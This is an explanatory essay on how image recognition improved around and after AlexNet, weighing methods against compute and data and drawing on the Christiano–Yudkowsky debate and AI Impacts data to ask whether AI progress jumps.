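Now suppose that three years pass and compute rises tenfold. The formula gives an accuracy of 73.2%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Better methods alone would raise accuracy to 68.8%, a gain of 8.1 points, but they add only 6.7 points if the extra compute is counted first. Compute adds 5.8 points if counted first and 4.4 if counted second. Neither order is more correct, so Erdil and Besiroglu average each factor's gains over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. In this example, methods get 59% of the credit and compute 41%.

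The next table has some of their results for real networks. BiT-L and ViT-e are later Google networks trained on many more photographs than the contest supplied.

| From | To | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none added |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

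Methods contributed most in the first few years after AlexNet, and compute and data mattered more later. One column of the original table mistakenly lists the fall in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points, when the other rows imply 13.8. Each factor's share of the gain comes from the fitted formula's predictions, so this mistake probably doesn't affect the shares.

Better methods contributed mostly by reducing the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. By this estimate, that amount halved every nine months. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the yearly reduction could have been as large as seven-eighths or less than a third. Any effect of methods on the amount of data needed was too small to distinguish from zero.

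The formula can't show whether progress in methods was steady, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant yearly rate. They had too few early models to estimate a rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. What they call algorithmic progress is the part of the gain that compute and data don't explain, so it also includes anything else that improved over time.

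### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained AlexNet and later networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which was 79.1% in their version. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improving at the classic rate of Moore's law would have made an elevenfold gain.

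The reduction in compute came from fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations per image. EfficientNet, the 2019 network, reached AlexNet's accuracy in 4 passes instead of 90, with half as many operations per image. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed only one-eleventh as many passes, so its total was 4.3 times lower. VGG-11, a smaller relative of Oxford's 2014 entry, needed about 40% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although it ended up more accurate.

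The estimated saving in computing power depends on small training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if the Toronto team had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Changing how fast the learning rate fell when training the later networks often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

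Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their own estimate is faster. Retrained copies of old networks may benefit from newer software, which hides part of the progress, and AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. In their formula, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy, every 6.7 months for 80% and every 0.67 months for 88%. The halving time is shorter for higher targets because the formula caps accuracy at $\sigma(D)$, however much compute is used. With AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, this cap is 85.6%, and reaching 84% would have taken over 400 million times AlexNet's compute. Slightly better methods raise the cap a little, which greatly reduces the compute needed for a target near it but hardly changes the compute needed for 60%.

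Nearly all of the tenfold range comes from the hardest target, though. Raising the target from 60% to 80% changes the halving time by only a month, and when Hernandez and Brown used ResNet-50's accuracy as their target, they got 17 months instead of 16. The choice of target therefore explains little of the difference between nine months and sixteen. With an interval of 4 to 25 months, the two estimates don't really conflict.

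### Karpathy's retraining of a 1989 network

A small 2022 experiment separates the effect of methods from that of data more cleanly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader, which had fewer than 10,000 parameters, and then improved it using only methods learned since. The original digits were apparently lost, so he used the same number of digits from MNIST, shrunk to the original size. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop, while the original had taken three days on a workstation.

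| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 design, retrained | 82 |
| With a modern loss function and optimiser | 72 |
| Also with randomly shifted training images | 43 |
| Also with dropout and AlexNet's way of zeroing negative values | 32 |
| 1989 design with seven times as many training digits | 54 |
| All the new methods and the extra digits | 24 |

New methods alone removed 50 of the 82 mistakes, and extra data alone removed 28. If we average over the two orders in which methods and data can be added, as in the Shapley value, methods account for 69% of the improvement and data for 31%. Shifted images, dropout and zeroing account for 40 of the 50 mistakes that methods removed. AlexNet used all three, but only dropout was new in 2012.

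Erdil and Besiroglu cite the experiment as showing that better methods can cut the error by more than half with no additional compute or data, but the improved version did use more compute. It made 80 passes through the training digits instead of 23, so training took nearly four times as long. Karpathy found that extra passes did little for the original design. They helped only with the newer methods, because those methods stopped the network from memorising its training set.

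He also tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer design that does very well on large collections of photographs. At this size it couldn't match the convolutional network, so a researcher who tested it only on the 7,000 digits would have seen no sign that it was worth pursuing.

### Steady gains or a few changes that need scale

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether better methods save the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size or a larger proportion in larger runs. Nearly all of this work is on language models, but it affects how one should interpret the vision results.

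Suppose the error of an old method falls with compute $F$ as $aF^{-\alpha}$, and that of a new one as $bF^{-\beta}$. The factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one is then

$$f(F) = k\,F^{\,1-\alpha/\beta},$$

where $k$ is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the saving grows with the budget. For instance, if $1-\alpha/\beta$ is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in compute quadruples it.

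Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted trends to hundreds of published models and found that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to find the source of that gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

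The large savings came from changes that save more compute at larger scales. The main one was the switch from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the size of 2023 training runs and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of text for another 3.7. Together, those two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that progress looks "more punctuated than smooth".

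Their calculation also shows how one invention can look like years of steady progress. In a series of ever larger Transformers that share the same design, the efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year because budgets grow, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. The halvings every nine or sixteen months in vision could partly have the same cause. A few good changes after AlexNet, together with steadily growing training runs, might produce a smooth curve even if ideas arrived in bursts.

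The evidence for this is weaker than some later work suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the importance of scale as conclusively shown. But the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending their curves far beyond that. They found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. They also concede that researchers have tuned Transformers far more than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better.

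Ho and colleagues had also tested for changing exponents and found the effect negligible. Their method may have missed it because compute and publication date rose together in the models they studied, which makes a saving that grows with compute hard to distinguish from one that grows with time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimates that the gain is the same at every scale, but acknowledges that it may vary.

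Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress in language models came from better training text. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) by comparing model designs and text collections from 2019 with those from around 2025. On what they call a naive reading, better data explains most of the gain. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that three published halving times of six to eight months agree only by coincidence, because two concern the cost of training and one concerns the cost of running a finished model.

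Better data is not a plausible explanation for the 2012 result, because every team in the contest trained on the same kind of photographs. A much more plausible explanation is that the result depended on scale. Convolutional networks were an old idea, and with little compute they may have been no better than Fisher vectors on photographs. If their advantage grew with compute, they would have overtaken Fisher vectors once somebody used enough. The gain could not then be divided into fixed shares for the idea and the compute, because each achieved little without the other.

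### Comparing old and new methods at equal cost

None of the vision estimates measures the 2012 step. Hernandez and Brown take AlexNet as their starting point, and Erdil and Besiroglu count years and inputs from it. The 65% share for better methods therefore describes ResNet-50's improvement over AlexNet, not AlexNet's over Fisher vectors. Hernandez and Brown believe AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed for its level of accuracy, but they didn't try to calculate by how much. They suspect that the largest savings often come before anyone reaches a new level of accuracy, when older methods would have needed impractical amounts of compute to get there.

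The fitted formula gives a rough idea of how much AlexNet depended on compute. On the 2010 test photographs, AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was 8.2 points higher than that of the best Fisher-vector program. According to the formula, a similar network trained with about a sixteenth of the compute would have lost that lead, though the uncertainty in the compute coefficient alone allows any factor from 6 to 300. If 16 is about right, the lead would have disappeared with the compute available two years earlier, assuming the doubling rate after 2010, or seven years earlier, assuming the previous rate. This is only a guess, because it applies the formula to less compute than the range it was fitted to, but it fits the idea that networks won when they did because training runs had become large enough.

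Answering this properly would require an experiment that trains methods from before and after 2012 with the same compute and the same images. It could compare four programs: a Fisher-vector system from 2011, a convolutional network using only techniques published by 2010, AlexNet, and a network from 2014. The experiment would train each program on 20,000, 160,000 and 1.28 million photographs, with compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and test them all on the same images. The Fisher-vector system's budget would have to include the operations it uses to compute its descriptors. Each program would also need an equal budget for trial runs.

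If the network limited to 2010 techniques came close to AlexNet's single-network error of about 18% at the full budget, compute would explain most of the step, and the network's results at smaller budgets would show whether anyone could have predicted the step. If its error stayed near 25% however much compute it had, the newer techniques, above all dropout, would explain the step instead. If the Fisher-vector system kept improving as its compute budget grew, the rival teams' 2012 results would understate what the older method could do. Xerox's gains from longer vectors suggest this is worth checking.

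The hardest part would be keeping hindsight out, because today's researchers know far more about training networks than anyone did in 2010. Even the copy of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown used probably started from better initial weights than the original. They considered asking able physicists and mathematicians who didn't know modern machine learning to work on such problems without access to recent results, but decided that it would cost too much.

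## Whether the same break appears outside the ImageNet contest

If convolutional networks overtook hand-designed features because training runs had become large enough, other vision tasks should show a similar break once researchers applied large networks to them. Several do, though not in 2012. Object detection improved sharply in late 2013, and face recognition did so some time between 2013 and 2018. Handwritten digit recognition shows no break.

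Vision researchers vigorously debated AlexNet's result at the 2012 ImageNet workshop, according to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013). The central issue was how far the result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, the older European contest.

### Object detection

In object detection, the program has to find every object from a list of categories and draw a rectangle around each one. The usual score is mean average precision, which is the mean of the program's average precision in each category. To calculate average precision for a category, the scorer goes through the program's rectangles in order of confidence and, at each correct one, notes what share of the rectangles so far are correct. Average precision is the average of these shares over all the real objects, with zero for any the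 program missed. Suppose the test photographs contain two dogs, and the program's first three dog rectangles are right, wrong and right. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision for dogs is 83%.

Girshick and colleagues describe progress on PASCAL VOC from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining systems and making minor changes to methods that already worked. Their program, R-CNN, uses an existing program to pick out about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object. It stretches or squeezes each region to 227 × 227 pixels and runs it through a network built like AlexNet, which turns the region into 4,096 numbers. A linear support vector machine for each category uses those numbers to score the region, and R-CNN drops any region that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. The table compares R-CNN with earlier programs on the 2010 test photographs.

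| Program | Features | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part models | Hand-designed | 33.4% |
| Amsterdam | Hand-designed | 35.1% |
| Regionlets | Hand-designed | 39.7% |
| SegDPM | Hand-designed | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | Convolutional network | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with adjusted rectangles | Convolutional network | 53.7% |

The comparison with Amsterdam is the most informative, because both programs used the same method to propose regions and ended with a support vector machine. Amsterdam described each region with about 360,000 numbers derived from SIFT. R-CNN used about 4,000 and scored 15 points higher, before adjusting its rectangles.

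Some of that gain came from extra data. R-CNN's network was first trained on the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs, while PASCAL VOC had about 20,000. Further training on PASCAL's own photographs added another 8 points. Hand-designed features couldn't have used ImageNet's labels in the same way, because people fix those features in advance. Being able to reuse earlier training is therefore an advantage of the method, but it also means that R-CNN is not independent of AlexNet. Its result is stronger evidence that AlexNet's advance was useful for another task than that there was a second advance of the same kind.

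On PASCAL VOC, the gain looks like a jump. After several years of small improvements, R-CNN's best version beat the leading program on the leaderboard by 13 points. But a convolutional network alone was not enough to produce that gain. At about the same time, another group trained a network to predict the rectangles around objects directly, and it scored 30.5% on the 2007 photographs, compared with 58.5% for R-CNN.

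The ImageNet contest added its own detection task in 2013, with 200 categories. The winning score rose from 22.6% that year to 43.9% in 2014. Most of the 2013 entries already used convolutional networks, but some of these scored very low. Toronto's scored 11.5% and one from the University of Illinois scored 1.0%. Amsterdam won with mostly hand-designed features. R-CNN, which its designers tested on the same photographs after the contest, scored 31.4%.

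The near-doubling also reflects both better methods and more data. The organisers enlarged the training set in 2014, and the winner, GoogLeNet, added photographs from the classification task. The best entry without outside photographs scored 37.2%. Russakovsky and colleagues used Amsterdam's results to separate the causes. Amsterdam's 2013 program improved to 26.3% when trained on the 2014 data. Its new program scored 32.0% on the same data, and 35.4% with the classification photographs added. More than half of Amsterdam's improvement therefore came from data. The share must have been smaller for GoogLeNet, because the organisers estimated that each of the two additions was worth one to four points, which together explains at most 8 of the 21 points between the winners.

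Two contests are too few to distinguish a jump from a fast pace, and ImageNet had no detection task before 2013 to provide a baseline. The gain is also less dramatic when measured by the gap to a perfect score, which fell from 77.4 to 56.1 points. That is 0.46 halvings, compared with 0.65 for AlexNet's reduction in error.

### Face recognition

Tests of face recognition go back much further, to 1993, when the US defence research agency DARPA started them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later took over and runs the tests on programs that companies submit. In the early tests, a program compared two pictures and decided whether they showed the same person. At a setting where programs wrongly accepted one stranger in a thousand, they wrongly rejected 79% of genuine matches in 1993, 54% in 1997 and about 20% in 2002, according to Jackson (2007), *Industry faces up to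 NIST challenge for better biometrics*. By the 2006 test the best programs rejected only 1%, according to Live Science's *Feds*, though some entrants did no better than the 2002 programs.

The later tests are harder because the program has to find a person in a large collection of pictures. NIST compared four groups that entered in both 2010 and 2013, and found improvements of between 10% and almost 30%. One group cut its error rate from 8.9% to 6.4%. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, repeated the 2013 test exactly, with the same pictures of 1.6 million people, mostly police mugshots. The best program of October 2013 failed to put the right person first in 4.1% of searches, while the best program of June 2018 failed in 0.23%.

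| Period | Task | Error rate | Halvings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1997 | Compare two pictures | 79% to 54% | 0.14 |
| 1997 to 2002 | Compare two pictures | 54% to 20% | 0.29 |
| 2002 to 2006 | Compare two pictures | 20% to 1% | 1.08 |
| 2010 to 2013 | Search a collection, one developer | 8.9% to 6.4% | 0.16 |
| 2013 to 2018 | Search a collection, best program | 4.1% to 0.23% | 0.89 |

The last two rows resemble the ImageNet contest, where the error fell by 0.13 halvings in 2011 and by 0.73 a year from 2013 to 2015. Grother and colleagues call the change "a revolution rather than the evolution" of 2010 to 2013, and attribute it to companies replacing their old programs with convolutional networks. NIST tests the programs without seeing how they work, so it relies on developers to say what methods they use. But at least 28 developers had overtaken the best program of 2013, so one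 company's secret method is unlikely to explain the change.

Later progress suggests a change of pace rather than a single jump around 2014, though the two test dates alone can't rule out a jump. Between February and June 2018, some developers cut their misses by as much as a factor of five, and NIST (2020) reported that the best program was by then substantially more accurate than any in the 2018 report. The size of the improvement also depends on how many false alarms an operator allows. If the limit is one search per thousand, the miss rate fell sixfold, from 9.7% to 1.6%, rather than eighteenfold.

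Face recognition improved faster from 2002 to 2006 than it did after 2013, which is evidence against the idea that machine vision was stuck until deep learning arrived. Better pictures explain a good part of the earlier gain. MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software* (2007) reports that the NIST official in charge of the test credited high-resolution photographs and three-dimensional face recognition. The article puts the gain since 2002 at a factor of ten rather than twenty. The change after 2013 is better evidence about methods, because NIST kept the pictures the same. But progress just before it, from 2010 to 2013, was unusually slow for the field.

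### Handwritten digits and tiny photographs

On the MNIST digits, progress was slow and steady. The error rate fell from LeNet-5's 0.8% in 1998 to IDSIA's 0.35% in 2011, which is 1.2 halvings in 13 years, or 0.09 a year. In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave the record as under 0.3%. The test has 10,000 digits, so going from 0.35% to 0.3% means reading five more correctly.

This series shows neither a jump nor a change of pace, but there was little room for either to appear. LeNet-5 already misread only about 80 of the test digits, and a program that suddenly became perfect in 2012 would have eliminated only about 30 remaining errors. No new method arrived late in the series either, so its smoothness is what we would expect if progress was gradual.

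CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, is in between. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran old and new methods on it. The best type of program from before convolutional networks, which computes many random features and trains a simple classifier on them, got 85.6% right. An early convolutional network got 88.5%. The difference is 0.32 halvings of the error, about half of AlexNet's step. The gap would probably have been larger at the time, because the researchers wrote their own version of the older method years later and gave it 256,000 features. With that much computation, the older method beats the 80.5% that IDSIA's network scored in 2011.

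Large networks therefore brought their clearest gains on full-sized photographs in many categories. The gains were much smaller on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain small images in ten categories. This fits the suggestion that the networks' advantage over older methods grows with scale, although these two datasets also left less room for improvement.

### A second ImageNet test set

Researchers had tried thousands of designs on the same ImageNet photographs and kept the ones that scored well, so some of the drop in contest error might have come from fitting those particular photographs rather than from better recognition. To check, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr at about the same time as the originals and showed them in grids of 48 to Mechanical Turk workers,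 who marked the ones that showed a given category. The researchers then chose 10,000 pictures that workers had marked about as often as the originals, and removed any with wrong labels.

| Program | Top-1 accuracy, original photographs | Top-1 accuracy, new photographs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
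| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every program scored lower on the new photographs by about the same amount, and their ranking hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If the later networks' scores had come from tuning to the old photographs, those networks should have lost the most. The fast progress after 2012 was therefore real, at least for photographs of this kind.

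AlexNet also kept its lead over Fisher vectors on the new photographs, at 19.9 points compared with 21.4 on the originals. But this lead is a poor measure of the gap in 2012, because the researchers could find no public program that matched the contest's best Fisher-vector entries, and their own version's top-5 accuracy was 17% lower than the published figures. On the 2010 photographs, AlexNet led a strong Fisher-vector program by 8.2 points in top-1 accuracy. In the retest, the older method, which used hand-designed features, lost about as much accuracy as the networks did, so the networks' higher accuracy did not come from greater dependence on the original test set.

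The overall drop is still large. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners, which is a loss of about five years of progress. The researchers think the new photographs were slightly harder. To test this, they made another set from the photographs that workers had marked most often, and accuracy rose to about 2 points above the original level. Average top-1 accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and hardest of their new sets, although all the pictures came from the same source and had correct labels.

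Top-5 accuracy differed by about 10 points between those two sets, which is as large as AlexNet's lead over Tokyo's entry. This is another reason to compare programs on the same photographs rather than compare winners from different years.

### Photographs from unusual angles

Flickr photographs have a bias that repeating the original collection procedure cannot remove. People share pictures that look good, so chairs stand upright in dining rooms and hammers lie on workbenches, and a network can use these patterns as clues. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the clues. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects at home, using an app that randomly assigned the room, the object's orientation and one of three camera angles. After checking the photographs, they kept 50,000 in 313 categories, 113 of which also appear in the ImageNet contest.

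The researchers tested six networks published between 2012 and 2018, from AlexNet onwards, on the shared categories. Each scored 40 to 45 points lower than it did on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. ResNet-152 named 29% of the objects correctly at the first guess. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the most and least favourable rooms, 20 points between object rotations, and 15 points between camera angles. When the researchers kept only the favourable conditions, the networks regained most of the lost accuracy. Training on some of the new photographs helped less than usual. After its last layer was retrained on 64 pictures of each category, ResNet-152 still got only half of the remaining pictures right.

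Barbu and colleagues tested no methods from before 2012, so their results don't directly show how much AlexNet improved on earlier methods, but they do put a limit on it. AlexNet's first guess is right for 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If it lost at least 40 points on ObjectNet, it named at most about 17% of the objects there, and its lead over Fisher vectors was at most about 17 points. AlexNet was therefore still close to useless on ObjectNet. Most of the improvement came from later networks, which fits a change of pace better than a single jump. Barbu and colleagues write that no network since AlexNet had made a large jump on their test, and that the gap to ImageNet showed no sign of closing.

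The gap has narrowed since. HyperAI's leaderboard *image classification on objectnet* lists 35.8% accuracy for NASNet-A, one of the networks in the 2019 study, and 72.2% for ALIGN, a later model that learned from pictures and captions on the web. The scores come from different papers, which may not all have followed the same rules, but different rules could not easily explain a doubling. In a preliminary test, seven annotators got around 95% right.

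### How good people are at the ImageNet test

The 5.1% human error rate for the ImageNet contest comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues report that this annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing five categories for each from a list of 1,000, with 13 example pictures per category. Labelling took about a minute per photograph on average, and several minutes for some breeds of dog. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8% on the same photographs. With 1,500 photographs, chance could move the human figure by about one percentage point in either direction.

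A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. In nearly half the mistakes, the annotator had never considered the correct category. To see how untrained people do, AI Impacts asked five of its staff and friends to try the task. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The sample was not random, and participants could take as long as they liked.

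"Human level" can therefore mean very different error rates. The table shows when a contest winner first did better than each of these people.

| Human result | Error rate | First winner with a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five testers | 26% | Xerox, 2011 (25.8%) |
| Median tester | 19% | AlexNet, 2012 (16.4%) |
| Second annotator | 12.0% | Clarifai, 2013 (11.7%) |
| Best of the five testers | 11% | GoogLeNet, 2014 (6.7%) |
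| First annotator | 5.1% | ResNet, 2015 (3.57%) |

AI Impacts takes the median tester as the untrained human level and the first annotator as the trained level. By that measure, machines took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, counting from LeNet in 1998, and then only three to pass the trained level. At the 2011 rate of improvement, an uncertain figure based on a single step, going from 19% to 5.1% would have taken nearly 15 years. Those three years are vivid evidence that progress was fast after 2012, but they reveal little about whether there was a jump in 2012 itself, when AlexNet passed the median tester but no one more accurate.

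Machines overtook people at different times on other tasks. They did so on traffic signs in 2011. On faces, the best programs were already more accurate than most people in NIST's 2006 test, so machines surpassed human performance on that task without deep learning.

People and networks also fail on different photographs, so a network can have the lower error rate and still make mistakes that no person would. About 37% of the first annotator's mistakes came from telling apart similar dogs, birds, monkeys or snakes, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, caused 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. Filters that change the colours of a photograph caused another 13% of GoogLeNet's errors.

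### Image recognition in 2025 and 2026

The contest's test leaves little room for improvement. The later program Florence got fewer than one photograph in a hundred wrong, and some of those photographs are mislabelled. The organisers' estimate that 0.3% of labels are wrong is based on only five cases, so the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 0.8%. Wrong labels could therefore account for anything from a tenth of Florence's errors to most of them. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, wrong labels are most common in categories such as bird species, which untrained workers can't reliably tell apart.

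Top-1 accuracy has a related problem, because many photographs have more than one reasonable label. When Recht and colleagues included original ImageNet photographs in the grids they showed workers, an average of 29% of the workers did not mark a photograph as showing its official category. When a program's answer differs from the official label, some of those workers might also have rejected that label. A difference of half a percentage point between two top programs can depend more on such photographs than on how well the programs recognise objects.

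Most people now use image recognition through multimodal models, which take pictures and text together and answer in sentences. In 2025, testers still found leading models misreading the hands of a clock, miscounting overlapping shapes, or reporting four legs on an animal in a picture edited to show five. The last error resembles the ObjectNet failures, because the model gives the answer that is usually right for such a picture. New models come out every few months, and specific failures like these are often soon fixed. These tests have no scores from before 2012, so they can't be used to compare hand-designed features with networks.

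## What the 2012 case says about future jumps in AI

People who forecast AI usually plot test scores against time or training compute, then extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach a level they care about, such as the ability to break into a computer network without help. This method fails if performance can jump far above the trend. AI Impacts began its study of past technologies partly to learn how likely AI is to depart from its trend on the way to human-level ability, since the answer affects which precautions are worth taking now.

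A jump would disrupt plans more than a change of pace would. Suppose a regulator projects from the current trend that AI will reach a dangerous level at the start of 2030, and plans to begin preparing two years earlier. If the pace of progress doubles at the start of 2027, AI reaches that level in mid-2028, but a year of faster results will have given some warning. If a single model in 2027 is instead four years ahead of the trend, AI reaches that level before anyone has started to prepare. A lead like AlexNet's, of three to six years, would be enough to defeat such a plan.

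### The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, several people who study the risks of AI debated in an online chat whether the most powerful systems would arrive gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected these systems to grow out of existing trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought they would need at least one more big idea, after which AI might improve abruptly.

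Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting advanced AI, brought up AlexNet while explaining Christiano's view. She wrote that new inventions start as poor prototypes and have a large effect on the world only after years of work and investment. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, for example, but commercial aircraft took decades more. On Christiano's view, AlexNet corresponds to the first flight, and AI since then to the later history of aircraft. Cotra thought Yudkowsky would instead compare the first flight to the arrival of human-level AI, and the AI of 2021 to travel before aeroplanes.

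Christiano himself described AlexNet and the transformer as big wins by groups that were small compared with the rest of the field, and predicted that such wins would keep shrinking as fields grew. He wrote that within a few years, he would be surprised if a clever idea helped as much as a fourfold increase in compute. But he estimated from the original transformer paper that the new design had cut the compute needed for translation about 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French. That was more than he had expected, and he counted it as evidence against his view.

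Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that individual contributions to a technology tend to average out, because thousands or millions of people contribute and history suggests that progress is not concentrated in a few enormous ideas. He granted that a milestone is more likely than usual to come at an unusually favourable point, citing AlexNet and the move of neural networks to graphics processors, but he thought most milestones do not. He expected progress to accelerate greatly once AI helped to improve AI, but thought an unprecedented leap in algorithms at the same moment would be a second unlikely event.

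Yudkowsky's answer was about AI in general, not AlexNet. He wrote that new things simply happen. His example was the Wright brothers, who built a machine that flew when earlier ones had not. People could fit it into a grand story about travel only afterwards. He saw no reason why the sizes of ships and bridges should be relevant to how intelligence works. He made an exception for steady graphs when someone knows what a given level means and that level is close compared with how far the graph already extends.

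The 2012 contest is an awkward example for Christiano's side. Cotra explained that Christiano expects gradual progress in measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of a mile of travel, but not necessarily in measures like the height a machine has flown. Top-5 error was the measure the contest's teams were trying to reduce. One could reply that the field was too small for Christiano's expectation to apply, but nearly all the teams in 2012 used Fisher vectors, and a larger field might only have produced more entries of the same kind. A larger field makes jumps less likely if people try different things, and Yudkowsky doubted that enough of them do.

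Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find questions on which their forecasts differed. One they found was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano, relying partly on trends in theorem-proving software, put the chance below 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky, who had thought it at least four times as likely. It doesn't show that progress jumped, because steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected would have led to the same result.

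### How often past technologies jumped

Rob Bensinger, who also took part in 2021, objected that other technologies are poor evidence about AI. In his view, how suddenly AI improves depends on facts about computer science and human thought, so many examples of gradual progress in technologies such as steamships barely change the odds of a jump. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that if big leaps are rare across many unrelated fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He thought forecasters should start from the general rate of big leaps and depart from it only for a specific reason, as the discovery of nuclear physics would have been for explosives.

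Shah's approach needs a general rate, and AI Impacts has the most detailed figures. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | Jump of at least 10 years | Jump of at least 100 years | At least 100 years, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |

More than half the trends contain a jump of at least ten years, but the researchers call this a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because they went looking for likely jumps. They may also have missed some jumps, since they followed some trends for only part of their history, but this bias is smaller. Another forecaster took 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia and judged that 12 had seen a big jump. That sample is fairer, but the forecaster based the judgments mostly on encyclopedia articles.

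Turning these counts into a yearly probability for AI is harder still. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. If that rate applied to a test with ten new records a year, the chance of a large jump in any one year would be about 13%. AI Impacts also gives an average rate of 0.1% per year of history. The 13% figure is more than a hundred times higher because some of the trends run for thousands of years with very few records. Only two of the areas are in AI, chess programs and the ImageNet contest, and neither had a jump of ten years.

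The figures do support the weaker claim that large jumps are uncommon but not extraordinary. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace fairly sharply at some point, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts suggests that a jump may therefore be a warning of more fast progress, though it calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Some of that overlap probably comes from the way jumps are calculated. Suppose a record that had been rising by one unit a year begins to rise by ten, and the next measurement comes two years later. The record has gained 20 units, which would have taken 20 years at the old rate, so the formula gives a jump of 18 years even though only the rate of progress has changed.

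### Jumps that someone could have seen coming

AI Impacts' data on Atlantic crossings include the Wright brothers' aeroplane and complicate Cotra's comparison. The aeroplane's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and aeroplanes didn't affect the record until 1919, when a converted bomber crossed without stopping at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. That flight added sixteen years of progress in aircraft to the record at once. AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean.

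Anyone who followed the speed and range of aircraft could have expected this. AI Impacts says people could also have expected the jump from the first intercontinental missile in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross even the shortest stretch of the Atlantic. Planes were far slower, so the record for the fastest crossing had to jump once rockets had enough range.

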